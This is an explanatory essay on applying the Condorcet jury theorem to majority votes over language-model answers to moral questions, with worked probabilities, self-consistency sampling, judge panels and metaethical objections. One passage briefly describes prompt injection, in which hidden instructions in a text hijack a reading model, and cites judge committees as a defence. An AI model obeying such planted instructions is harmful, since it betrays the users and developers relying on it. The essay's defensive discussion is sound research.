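# Majority votes among AI models on moral questions: does the Condorcet jury theorem apply?

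## What does the jury theorem say, and how is it applied to language models?

The Condorcet jury theorem is a result in probability about majority votes, published in 1785 by the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet. It states that if the members of a group judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, then their majority is more reliable than any one of them and approaches certainty as the group grows. Political theorists use the theorem to argue for democracy. AI researchers and developers use the same reasoning when they ask a language model the same question many times, or ask several models, and keep the most common answer.

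Suppose a developer wants to know whether a nurse may read a friend's medical file out of worry. The developer asks one model nine times, or nine models once each. Six answers are "unacceptable" and three are "acceptable", so the developer records "unacceptable". Whether this majority verdict deserves more trust than a single answer depends on how the nine answers were produced, and the theorem's assumptions define the conditions precisely.

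### The theorem and its arithmetic

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives the modern statement of the theorem. A group chooses between two options, exactly one of which is correct, and adopts the option with more than half the votes. Every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, called the voter's competence, which must exceed one half for the optimistic result. The voters are independent, so learning that one of them erred doesn't change the probability that another did. Whether moral questions have a correct option in this sense is disputed.

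The theorem also requires sincere votes, meaning that each voter picks the option they believe is correct. People may vote insincerely even when they all want the right outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a nine-member jury in which one juror believes the defendant is guilty. She reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, so she votes for innocence against her own judgment. A model answering a prompt that doesn't mention a vote has no reason to make this calculation, so sincerity is probably the least troublesome assumption for language models.

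Two conclusions follow. Adding voters, two at a time to keep the number odd, raises the probability that the majority is correct. And as the number of voters grows without limit, that probability approaches 1. For an odd number *n* of voters it equals

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here *k* is the number of correct votes. The term $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the chance that one particular set of *k* voters is right and everyone else wrong, and the binomial coefficient in front of it counts how many such sets there are. The sum runs over every value of *k* that makes a majority. With three voters of competence 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, which gives 0.784 in total. The same calculation for other group sizes, and for two other levels of competence, gives these probabilities of a correct majority:

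| Voters | Competence 0.7 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.733 | 0.267 |
| 25 | 0.983 | 0.846 | 0.154 |

To see why the numbers in the first column rise, consider what two extra voters can change. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, build a short proof on this step. Two newcomers can overturn a majority only if it rests on a single vote and both of them vote against it. Take three voters of competence 0.7. Their majority is wrong by one vote 18.9% of the time, and two newcomers are both right 49% of the time, so they rescue the group in 9.3% of cases. The majority is right by one vote 44.1% of the time, but two newcomers are both wrong only 9% of the time, so they spoil a correct verdict in 4.0% of cases.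 The net gain is 5.3 percentage points, the step from 0.784 to 0.837. In general, with $n = 2m+1$ voters, the gain from adding two more is

$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

Everything in this expression is positive except possibly the last factor, whose sign depends on whether competence lies above or below one half.

The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. As votes accumulate, the share of correct votes settles near *p*, so if *p* is above one half, the share will almost always be above one half too. How quickly this happens depends heavily on *p*. When *p* is 0.8, a majority of thirteen voters is right more than 99% of the time (Grofman and colleagues). When *p* is 0.51, the majority of nine answers from a voter is only slightly more accurate than a single answer. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin 2001) reports that even a majority of 1,001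 such voters is right only about 74% of the time.

When voters' competence is below one half, a majority is less likely to be right than a single voter. Nine voters of competence 0.4 reach the correct verdict only about 27% of the time, against 40% for one of them alone, and a large enough group is almost certainly wrong. The vote count alone can't show whether competence is below one half. According to a later article co-written by Goodin, a 60 to 40 split in a large electorate fits an average competence of either 0.60 or 0.40. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that voters who discover they are wrong more often than right can reverse their answers. But discovering this requires an answer key or some other outside check, and a developer who had one for moral questions would have less need of the vote.

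Real voters are rarely equally competent. Grofman and colleagues report that the majority's chance of being right still approaches 100% as the group grows, provided average competence stays above one half. But a larger group is no longer always more accurate. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best voter alone. A developer who combines one strong model with several weaker ones can lose accuracy in the same way, even if every model is better than chance and all errors are independent.

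The theorem also extends to more than two options. List and Goodin prove a version for plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even if it has less than half. Each voter needs only to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. For example, if each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.4 and three wrong options with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the vote picks the correct option 77% of the time with 51 voters and 98% of the time with 301, although each voter is wrong 60% of the time. The correct option needs only a modest lead when errors are spread over many options, but it loses if enough of them fall on a single wrong one.

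### Samples, temperature and panels

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose a model must answer in one word, and at temperature 1 it gives "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 and "acceptable" 0.2. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "unacceptable" rises to about 0.94. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so nine requests return essentially the same answer. An answer drawn with some randomness is called a sample.

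Self-consistency is the practice of sampling many responses to the same question and keeping the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompt the model to reason step by step before it answers, sample several responses at a temperature above zero, then discard the reasoning and count the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model rose from 56.5% with a single response at temperature 0 to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. The models are long out of date, but the method has hardly changed. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) describes the same procedure at temperature 0.8.

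The usual explanation for the gain is closer to List and Goodin's theorem than to Condorcet's. A sum can be wrong in many ways, so wrong answers are less likely to agree with each other than right ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose most common answer can still be right if its errors differ from one another. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives the same rationale. This advantage disappears when the answer must be "acceptable" or "unacceptable", because every error is then the same answer and competence has to exceed one half. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. Voting removed about a quarter of PaLM's errors on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with about two fifths on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. The two sets differ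 in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but there is little reason to expect voting on a two-way moral question to produce as large a gain as it does in arithmetic.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that repeated samples from a fixed model, with a fixed prompt and fixed settings, are independent draws with the same probability of being correct. These samples therefore satisfy the binomial formula exactly, which human jurors never do. The formula applies to each question separately, using the model's probability of answering that question correctly, even when that probability is below one half.

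In a panel, different models each give a verdict on the same question. The temperature can be zero, because the variety is meant to come from the models themselves. People who use panels hope that models from different companies, with different training, will make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) traces this intuition to the jury theorem, but reports that on tests of language inference, nine models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

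### Three uses of the vote

The simplest use is to answer a question, as the developer in the nurse example does. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) does this outside ethics and is unusually explicit, printing the binomial formula as its justification. The researchers had one model classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings under three different input arrangements. Individually, these were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the three are not independent and calls the result consistent with weak correlation. That seems generous, since the vote improved on the best arrangement by one point, while three independent voters with those accuracies would reach about 94%, an improvement of more than seven points.

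Developers also use votes to grade the output of other models. A model in this role, called a judge, may score an answer by itself, compare it with a reference answer, or choose the better of two answers. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists known faults of single judges, including a preference for their own output and sensitivity to the order in which answers appear. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed a panel instead. Three smaller models from three companies each scored an answer independently, and a voting rule combined the scores. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as the much larger GPT-4 and agreed more closely with human graders on one set of factual questions, scoring 0.763 against 0.627 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Part of that lead came from the prompt, since GPT-4's score rose to 0.725 when the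 researchers told it not to overthink. The task was also to check whether an answer matched a reference, where a shared outlook among the models can affect the result far less than it can in a moral judgment.

Such panels have become routine in later work. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends committees of judges as a defence against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text hijack the model that reads it. It cites the jury theorem for the committees' accuracy but acknowledges that overlapping training data rules out full independence. In *SLMJury* (2026), three small models vote "correct" or "incorrect" on each solution, and the verdict is undefined if neither label gets two votes. The researchers drew every panel from the same five top judges, which were three versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each panel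 therefore had at least two models from the same family, enough to decide the verdict if they agreed.

The remaining use is to produce training labels. Training usually requires examples with known answers, but nobody has written down the answers to many questions. A developer can instead sample a model many times, or poll a panel, and treat the majority verdict as correct. This kind of label is called a pseudo-label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* observes that a majority vote already behaves like an implicit reward model, meaning a program that scores final answers for correctness. The developer can then train the model by rewarding it whenever its answer matches the majority. The trained model tends to give the majority verdict the first time it is asked. In the nurse example, a user who asks once would probably hear "unacceptable" and would have no way to know that three of the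 nine original answers were the opposite.

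## Can a moral verdict be correct in the sense the theorem needs?

A voter can be right 70% of the time only if there is a correct answer. The jury theorem assumes that one option is correct before the voting starts and stays correct regardless of who votes, how many vote, or what rule turns the votes into a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a standard process-independent. A criminal trial clearly has one, since the defendant either committed the crime or didn't. It is much less obvious what would make "unacceptable" the correct answer in the nurse example.

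The standard of correctness can be a timeless moral law or a set of moral facts that a society has constructed before the vote. But a verdict can't count as correct merely because the majority chose it, since the majority would then be right by definition and the theorem would be trivial.

### Three meanings of "correct"

Goodin and Spiekermann's *An epistemic theory of democracy* uses the jury theorem to defend majority rule and offers three accounts of what could make a political or moral decision correct.

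Moral realism holds that facts about what is morally valuable make moral judgments true or false. Realists usually add that these facts don't depend on anyone's opinion. On this view, discrimination against women is wrong even in a society where everyone approves of it. Likewise, "unacceptable" is the correct answer about the nurse if reading the file is wrong, even if everyone believes otherwise.

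Conventionalism holds that communities create their moral norms, and that a decision is correct if the community's prevailing norms recommend it. The answer about the nurse could therefore differ between two countries with different attitudes to medical privacy.

Majoritarianism starts from the fact that people in one community often have different values. On this view, the correct decision is the one that is correct from the point of view of the larger group. A majority of 51% is enough, whereas conventionalism needs a fairly broad consensus. Goodin and Spiekermann do add limits to prevent a tyranny of the majority.

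They don't choose between the three, because they think any of them makes moral verdicts correct or incorrect in the sense the theorem needs. They also consider applying the theorem only to factual questions, but find that facts and values are too entangled in practice to separate. In the nurse example, whether she did wrong depends partly on the factual question of whether her friend would have minded.

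### The argument from disagreement

Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, argues that none of the three accounts rescues the theorem. (Metaethics is the study of what moral judgments mean and what, if anything, makes them true.) He writes about members of parliaments, and his argument against combining the theorem with realism goes as follows:

1. If realism is true, moral facts don't change constantly and don't differ from country to country.
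2. If legislators are competent, independent and sincere, a large legislature almost always finds the correct option. With 600 members who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time.
3. Legislatures that face the same moral question should therefore nearly always agree. Two legislatures of that size would give the same answer at least 98% of the time.
4. They don't. Some parliaments have legalised same-sex marriage, active euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused, and majorities within a single country change their minds.
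5. So at least one of the theorem's conditions fails.

The conclusion leaves open which condition fails. Schamberger mostly suspects that voters aren't competent, but the problem could also be that their votes aren't independent. Members of one parliament grew up in the same culture and follow the same news. In the extreme case, every member follows the national opinion, which is right 55% of the time. Two such parliaments would agree only about half the time, even though the average member is right more often than wrong. So the argument is much better evidence against the claim that majorities are almost certainly right than against the claim that voters are competent. This doesn't help a defender of the theorem much, since the theorem needs both conditions.

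In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) examines several arguments from disagreement against moral realism and concludes that some clearly fail, while others raise a challenge that realism may well be able to meet. But Schamberger only needs realism to be incompatible with reliable majorities, not false. Realists commonly explain moral disagreement by saying that people are biased or poorly informed, which helps him because it is compatible with realism but casts doubt on the voters' competence.

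A different reply is that parliaments don't really contradict each other, because the correct law depends on local circumstances. More public spending may be right for a rich country in a slump and wrong for a heavily indebted one. Schamberger accepts this but thinks it explains only a small part of the differences between their laws. He imagines members of the British parliament and the US Congress settling permanently in each other's countries, getting to know them well, and then swapping seats. He expects that the British politicians would raise American spending on health care and cut the military budget, although American circumstances hadn't changed. This prediction is untested but plausible. Circumstances seem to explain even less of the disagreement over same-sex marriage or euthanasia. Utilitarians judge laws by how well they satisfy people's preferences, which vary between countries,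 yet they rarely recommend opposite laws for different countries on these questions.

Defenders can also argue that democracies are young and may yet converge on the correct answers. For example, when Schamberger wrote, no parliament that had legalised same-sex marriage had later abolished it. He replies that many Western states also converged on tighter immigration and asylum rules in the 2010s, which he thinks most political philosophers would call a moral decline. We can count convergence as progress only if we already have some idea of which answers are correct.

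The most important reply for model votes is that voters only have to pick the better of the options on offer slightly more often than a coin would, which is easier than finding the ideal law. Goodin and Spiekermann make this reply, and say it is hard to see how people in general could do worse than that. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, thinks they easily could. People's views on many issues form a system, and if the system is bad, they can be wrong repeatedly. In a systematically racist society, a coin might do better than the voters on questions about race. Estlund adds that the better of two final options may still be worse than one that never reached the ballot. The easier task also doesn't explain the disagreement in step 4, because parliaments that voted on same-sex marriage chose between the same two options and still gave opposite answers.

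### The argument from mixed motives

Under conventionalism and majoritarianism, the correct answer is easier to find. Legislators can use polls and advisers to learn what their community values, so Schamberger accepts that they could be competent. But he objects that many of them vote on other grounds, such as what they think is in the national interest, their conscience, or their party's position. If the correct law is the one that fits the community's norms, he expects these legislators to vote for it only rarely.

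"Rarely" seems too pessimistic. A legislator's conscience developed in the same community whose norms define the correct answer, so it should often agree with those norms. The definition of competence also matters. Schamberger defines it by what voters believe, and then needs sincerity to connect the belief to the vote. If competence is the probability of casting a correct vote, as in the jury theorem's formula, motives matter only insofar as they change that probability.

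Majoritarianism has a separate problem, which Schamberger mentions in a note. Suppose 100 people each vote for whichever option they believe is better for them. Option A is better for 60 of them and option B for the other 40. If the first group recognises its own interest 60% of the time and the second group 90% of the time, A receives 36 votes from the first group and 4 from the second. It loses by 40 to 60, although it was better for most people and the average voter was right 72% of the time. So average competence above one half is not enough unless the two groups are also about equally good at recognising their own interest.

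Both accounts also have a morally troubling implication. If the prevailing opinion defines the correct answer, a ban on same-sex marriage is correct wherever most people disapprove of such marriages. A critic could object that the ban no longer matches public opinion, but not that public opinion is wrong.

### What changes when the voters are models

The argument from mixed motives is weaker against language models than against politicians. A model has no party and no seat to lose, and a developer can state the standard in the prompt by asking whether the nurse's act is wrong, whether it breaks the norms of her country, or whether most people there would call it wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union to show how much such wording matters. Asking whether voters "prefer" to remain invites a preference, while asking whether membership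 is "better for the UK" invites a judgment that could be true or false. The actual question was whether the UK "should" remain, which people can read either way.

A prompt worded only as "acceptable or unacceptable?" has the same ambiguity. One model's answer may reflect common opinion while another's follows from a principle about privacy. A majority vote then adds up answers to different questions, and there is no single standard by which all nine could be correct.

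Competence also depends on which options voters are given. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a problem, raised by Estlund, in which one option is much more specific than the other. Voters may be good at choosing between a road bridge and a footbridge. But if they must choose between a two-lane road bridge with plants but no street lights and any other bridge, they will probably reject the first option even when it is correct, because something so specific seems unlikely. A developer who asks models to choose between "wrong, but only because she didn't ask her friend first" and "any other verdict" could push competence below one half in the same way, without changing the models or the facts of the case.

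Developers usually train models partly on ratings, which makes answers that raters like more likely, roughly as a wish to please affects what a politician says. Whether this helps depends on what "correct" means. Under conventionalism or majoritarianism, ratings from a fair sample of the community would push a model towards the correct answers. The same ratings would push it towards popular answers even when those are false, if realism is right. In practice the raters are rarely a fair sample of any community, so even a conventionalist has reason to doubt that the training helps.

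Hill and Garner, in *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, review how the wish for approval affects people's moral judgments. In one American study, 26% of liberals said they wanted to restrict immigration when researchers asked them directly, but an indirect method put the figure at 71%. Some people also change their views rather than hide them. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, people judging the length of lines were wrong 1% of the time on their own and 37% of the time after several others had given the same wrong answer. Hill and Garner conclude that moral judgments made under social pressure are probably not independent enough for the jury theorem to apply.

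The comparison with models is only an analogy. In a simple vote the models don't see each other's answers, so the kind of pressure Asch studied is absent. The pressure on models comes earlier, in training, and may be similar for every model on the panel.

The argument from disagreement applies to models with little change. If realism is true and models can detect moral facts, different models should agree, as should successive versions of one model and the same model answering in different languages. When two of them give opposite answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. Agreement among models is harder to interpret than agreement among parliaments, because the models learned from much of the same text.

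### If moral judgments are neither true nor false

Some philosophers reject all three accounts. They hold that "the nurse acted wrongly" expresses disapproval, much as booing does, and so can't be true or false. Estlund thinks a minimal notion of truth is enough to answer this objection. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust, and few people believe that nothing is just or unjust. Many philosophers who think moral judgments express attitudes could accept this use of "true". But truth in this minimal sense doesn't give a researcher anything to measure. If calling a verdict true is only a way of endorsing it, the models she finds most competent will be the ones whose verdicts she already shares.

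Even if no moral verdict were correct, a vote could still be useful, for example as a way to represent what people think. It would then have to be judged by how well it matches public opinion, which requires models whose views resemble the public's. Agreement among six of nine models is little evidence that two thirds of the public agree. A majority verdict also leaves out how many people disagreed, which a fair summary of opinion would report.

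A vote might instead produce a compromise, but choosing the most common answer is a poor way to find one. Suppose four of nine models call an act "fine", three call it "a minor wrong" and two call it "a serious wrong". The most common verdict is "fine", although five of the nine think the act was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the median as a rule for combining grades. The median is the middle verdict when all nine are sorted from mildest to harshest, which here is "a minor wrong". Four models would prefer a milder verdict and two a harsher one, so neither group is a majority.

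A vote might also aim at a coherent set of moral views. A few aggregation methods are designed for this, but majority voting isn't, as an example in Estlund shows. A university gives tenure only to people who are excellent at both teaching and research. One committee member thinks the candidate is excellent only at teaching, a second only at research, and a third at both. Two of the three therefore think she is excellent at teaching, and two think she is excellent at research, but only one would give her tenure. In the same way, a panel of models could endorse two moral principles and reject what follows from them, even if every model on it were consistent.

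Fairness is another common reason to vote. Estlund objects that if fairness were all that mattered, a coin flip would be as good as an election, because it gives no one more influence over the result than anyone else. He thinks jury verdicts and elections can bind people even when the result is wrong, because the procedure tends to get things right in a way acceptable to all reasonable points of view. It is hard to see how a vote among models could have this kind of authority. Nobody owes a model an equal say, and even real expertise wouldn't be enough, because Estlund would still ask "what makes you boss?" of anyone who expects obedience because they know better.

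### What studies of models count as correct

Researchers can't wait for philosophers to agree before they test models. They choose an answer key, and the answer it gives to a question is called the reference verdict. Studies of models on moral questions mostly take theirs from one of four places:

| Source of the reference verdict | What "accurate" means | Account of correctness it fits best |
|---|---|---|
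| Votes on Reddit, where users describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong | Agrees with most voters on that forum | Majoritarianism, for one online community |
| The Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare | Agrees with most people who took the survey | Majoritarianism, or conventionalism if researchers separate the countries |
| Labels from ethicists or other experts | Agrees with those experts | Realism, if the experts are good at finding moral facts |
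| The most common answer among the models themselves | Agrees with the other models | None of the three |

In every row, "accuracy" means agreement with some group. A developer who wants to predict the opinions of Reddit users can use that score directly, but a realist also needs to know how often the group is right, which the score doesn't measure. Suppose a reference verdict is morally correct on 80% of two-option questions, and a model agrees with it on 90%. The model could be morally correct on anywhere from 70% to 90% of the questions, depending on whether it disagrees with the group where the group is right or where it is wrong. A morally perfect model would score only 80% on this test, so it would rank below this model, which shares at least half of the group's mistakes.

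A majoritarian faces a smaller problem, which the jury theorem describes. If we draw people at random from a community and ask for their honest opinions, each has a probability above one half of giving the community's majority opinion, by definition. The draws are independent, so the theorem's assumptions hold, and the majority of a large enough sample will almost certainly be correct. But a small sample is unreliable when opinion is divided. If 55% of the community would say "unacceptable", the majority of eleven random people will say so only about 63% of the time. More than a third of the reference verdicts on such questions would be wrong even by the majoritarian's standard. Users of a forum, or people who choose to take an online survey, aren't a random sample either, and collecting more of their answers doesn't correct for that.

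Expert labels avoid the objection that popular opinion may be prejudiced, but someone has to decide who the experts are. Without an answer key, we can't count how often a supposed expert is right, so we look at training, care and reputation instead. According to Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, defenders of democracy also judge decisions indirectly, by examining what goes into the election. He argues that this runs into a measurement problem well known in the philosophy of science. Moral experts raise the same problem, because to know that training in ethics leads to correct verdicts, we would need some correct verdicts to compare with.

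An accuracy score also treats all errors alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more flexible standard that gives each combination of verdict and truth its own value, so that convicting an innocent person can count as worse than acquitting a guilty one. What those values should be is itself a moral question. Suppose one model wrongly calls 10 acts in 100 acceptable, while another wrongly calls 20 in 100 unacceptable. The first is more accurate. But if wrongly calling an act acceptable is five times as bad as wrongly calling one unacceptable, the first model's errors add up to 50 units of harm and the second's to 20.

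The models' own consensus is the weakest of the four standards. Another panel's earlier consensus at least exists before the vote. But if the reference verdict comes from the same models the study is testing, the majority is correct by definition, and the verdict can change when a model joins or leaves. Individual models will also look competent, whatever they know. If nine models answered a two-option question by flipping coins, each would agree with the majority of the nine about 64% of the time.

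## Are models better than chance on moral questions?

Suppose a researcher accepts one of these answer keys and finds that a model's single answers match it on 69% of two-option questions. That is better than the 50% expected from random guessing, but it is an average over many questions. The jury theorem requires a probability above one half of being right on the particular question the voters are answering.

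Estlund illustrates competence with an example in which each voter knows the answers to exactly 51% of a pile of true-or-false questions. Suppose the voters get the rest wrong. Their average competence is then 51%, regardless of which answers each of them knows. If each voter knows a different random 51%, slightly more than half of a very large group will be right about any given question, so the majority will be right about almost all of them. If they all know the same 51%, the majority will be right about only 51% of the questions, however large the group is.

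### Average and per-question competence

Per-question competence is the probability of a correct verdict on one particular question. With very many independent votes, the majority is almost certainly right wherever this exceeds one half and almost certainly wrong wherever it is lower, so its accuracy over a whole set of questions is the share of questions above one half. (Questions at exactly one half count for half.)

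Take two invented models. Model A has a competence of 0.8 on 70% of questions and 0.3 on the other 30%, so a single answer is right 65% of the time. Model B has a competence of 0.95 on 60% of questions and 0.3 on the other 40%, so a single answer is right 69% of the time. Applying the binomial formula to each group of questions separately gives the accuracy of a majority of samples:

| Votes per question | Model A | Model B |
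|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 70.8% | 66.5% |
| 9 | 71.6% | 64.0% |
| 25 | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Limit | 70% | 60% |

Model B is the better choice for a developer who asks once, but model A is better for one who takes a majority vote of nine answers. Voting removes a model's occasional wrong answers on questions it usually gets right, but also its occasional right answers on questions it usually gets wrong. In the limit of many votes, model A gains 14 percentage points from the first effect and loses 9 from the second, while model B gains 3 and loses 12.

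Model A's accuracy peaks at nine votes and then falls. Adding votes removes its errors on the 0.8 questions faster than its right answers on the 0.3 questions, because 0.3 is closer to one half. A developer who tried one, three, five and nine samples would see accuracy improve each time and might wrongly conclude that 25 would be even better.

Voting also lowers accuracy most when a model is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If competence on a question is 0.45, a single answer is right nearly half the time, but a large enough majority is almost never right. If competence is 0.02, voting can lower accuracy by at most two percentage points.

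Average accuracy is very weak evidence of which of these patterns a model has. If a model has a 69% chance of being right on every question, voting raises its accuracy towards 100%. If it is always right on 38% of questions and has a slightly less than 50% chance of being right on each of the others, its average accuracy is also about 69%, but voting lowers it towards 38%.

Real models behave very differently from one moral question to another. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking two older OpenAI models for advice on two classic dilemmas, 1,000 times per model for each dilemma. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5% of its responses, advised against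 it in 30.7%, and evaded the question or refused in the rest. It never advised pushing the man, and advised against it 89% of the time. o1-mini almost always advised pulling the lever, and it advised pushing the man in 40.1% of its responses and not pushing him in 19.4%. A majority vote over each model's clear answers would therefore give opposite verdicts on the footbridge dilemma. If one of those verdicts is correct, the model that gave the other has a competence below one half on that question, and taking more samples from it would make its majority more likely to be wrong.

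### A theorem for questions of varying difficulty

*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) builds this variation into the jury theorem. In the paper's example, a government asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists don't talk to each other, but they have all read the same misleading evidence about the health of the banks, so they tend to be wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat this evidence, and everything else that influences several voters at once, as part of the problem the group faces. Their first premise is that votes are independent once the problem, defined this way, is held fixed, and repeated samples from one model satisfy this premise.

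The other premise replaces the old competence condition. Competence may now differ from problem to problem, but it must be the same for all voters on any given problem. For every ε, a competence of ½ + ε must also be at least as probable as a competence of ½ − ε. For example, problems where competence is 0.8 must be at least as common as problems where it is 0.2.

Under these premises a larger group is never less accurate than a smaller one, and is usually more accurate. But its accuracy approaches

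$$\Pr\left(p > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\left(p = \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *p* is the competence on a randomly chosen problem. This limit is below 1 unless competence exceeds one half on every problem. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustrations, competence is 1 on 10% of problems, 0.8 on 20%, 0.6 on 35%, 0.4 on 20%, 0.2 on 10% and 0 on 5%. One voter is right 57% of the time, three voters are right 59% of the time, and a huge group is right 65% of the time. Large groups are fallible but better than small ones.

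The jury theorem needs the competence premise to conclude that extra votes make a majority more accurate. In the formula for two extra votes, the gain in accuracy depends on $p(1-p)$ and $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that a model answers the question correctly. The value of $p(1-p)$ is the same for $p = 0.8$ and $p = 0.2$, but $2p-1$ is 0.6 for $p = 0.8$ and −0.6 for $p = 0.2$. Two extra votes therefore help on a 0.8 question as much as they hurt on a 0.2 question. If every question below one half can be paired with a different question equally far above it, the total losses can't exceed the total gains.

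Model B breaks this premise because 40% of its questions are at 0.3 and none are at 0.7. Its many questions at 0.95 can't compensate, since it already answers them almost perfectly. Model A has no questions at 0.7 either, which is why its accuracy can fall after nine votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a counterexample in which competence is 0.99 on half of all problems and 0.49 on the other half. A single voter is right 74% of the time, but a large enough group is right only about 50% of the time. Accuracy declines very slowly because 0.49 is so close to one half, and 1,001 voters are still right about 63% of the time.

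To check the premise for a real model, a researcher would need an answer key and many samples per question. Extra votes can't raise the limit, but Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that education and discussion can, because they make more problems easy. For a developer, the equivalent of education and discussion would be a better model or a prompt that supplies missing facts.

### Evidence that models do better than a coin

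A voter who is merely ignorant has a one-half chance of answering a two-option question correctly. To do worse, the voter must tend towards the wrong answer. Goodin and Spiekermann's modest presumption of competence therefore applies to models as well as people.

Many moral questions are also easy. In 2023, researchers at FAR AI and Columbia University tested 28 models on about 1,360 scenarios, some clear-cut and some ambiguous. The Decoder describes a clear-cut one, in which a driver approaching a pedestrian can either brake or accelerate. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) summarises earlier work as finding that models mirror human preferences when there is little ambiguity. A model's chance of answering such questions correctly is probably close to 1, so a majority vote adds little to a single answer.

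Agreement is lower on harder questions. Sauter and Schirmer compared models with 132 people on 20 ambiguous scenarios, each of which challenged a moral rule such as "do not kill". They classed each verdict as keeping the rule, breaking it, or undecided. The best-matching models from six developers agreed with the human result on 35% to 65% of the scenarios. Blind guessing among three categories would agree about a third of the time, so most of these models did better than guessing. Still, 65% is only 13 of the 20 scenarios, and it measures agreement with people who were often divided themselves.

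Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, quotes the psychologist Maximilian Maier on a comparison in which people rated models' moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. These ratings are evidence of competence only if the raters can recognise correct advice, and raters who share a model's mistake will approve of it. Chat models are also trained partly to get good ratings. Even accurate ratings of advice in general wouldn't show which questions a model tends to get wrong, and those are the questions that matter for a vote.

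### How a voter can do worse than a coin

A systematic prejudice of the kind Estlund describes pushes accuracy below one half on a whole block of questions. A model might judge theft, lies and broken promises well and still be wrong on most questions about one despised group. If those questions make up 5% of a test, the model's average score will hardly show the problem, but a majority vote among such models will get nearly all of them wrong. Estlund also doubts that we are justified in assuming any particular margin above chance, and a tiny margin would help little even with a thousand voters.

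Majorities in many societies accepted slavery, denied women the vote and supported prison sentences for homosexuality. Asking more people in those societies would only have confirmed these errors. Language models learn from text that records such opinions, but the same text also records the later arguments against them, and current models readily condemn slavery. The more serious worry is opinions that are common today but that later generations will reject. Nobody can list these with confidence, and they count as correct in an answer key based on current opinion.

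This argument is good evidence that most people are more likely to be wrong than right on some moral questions, and therefore that models trained on what people write probably are too. It doesn't establish how many such questions there are. Past errors are more memorable than the everyday judgments that people got right, so a list of them can't be used to estimate the number.

### Errors that need no answer key

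Some errors are visible without an answer key. If a model calls the nurse's act acceptable, but calls it unacceptable when the same question is reworded, at least one answer is wrong under any of the three accounts of correctness.

Such contradictions limit a model's accuracy. Suppose a test consists of pairs of equivalent two-option questions, and a model contradicts itself on a share *d* of the pairs. Exactly one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so the model's accuracy is at most $1 - d/2$. A model that contradicts itself on 40% of pairs is right at most 80% of the time. Its accuracy may be much lower, because both answers in a consistent pair can be wrong. If each of two contradictory answers is the one the model usually gives to that wording, its competence on one of the wordings is below one half, and a majority vote over many samples of that wording will be wrong.

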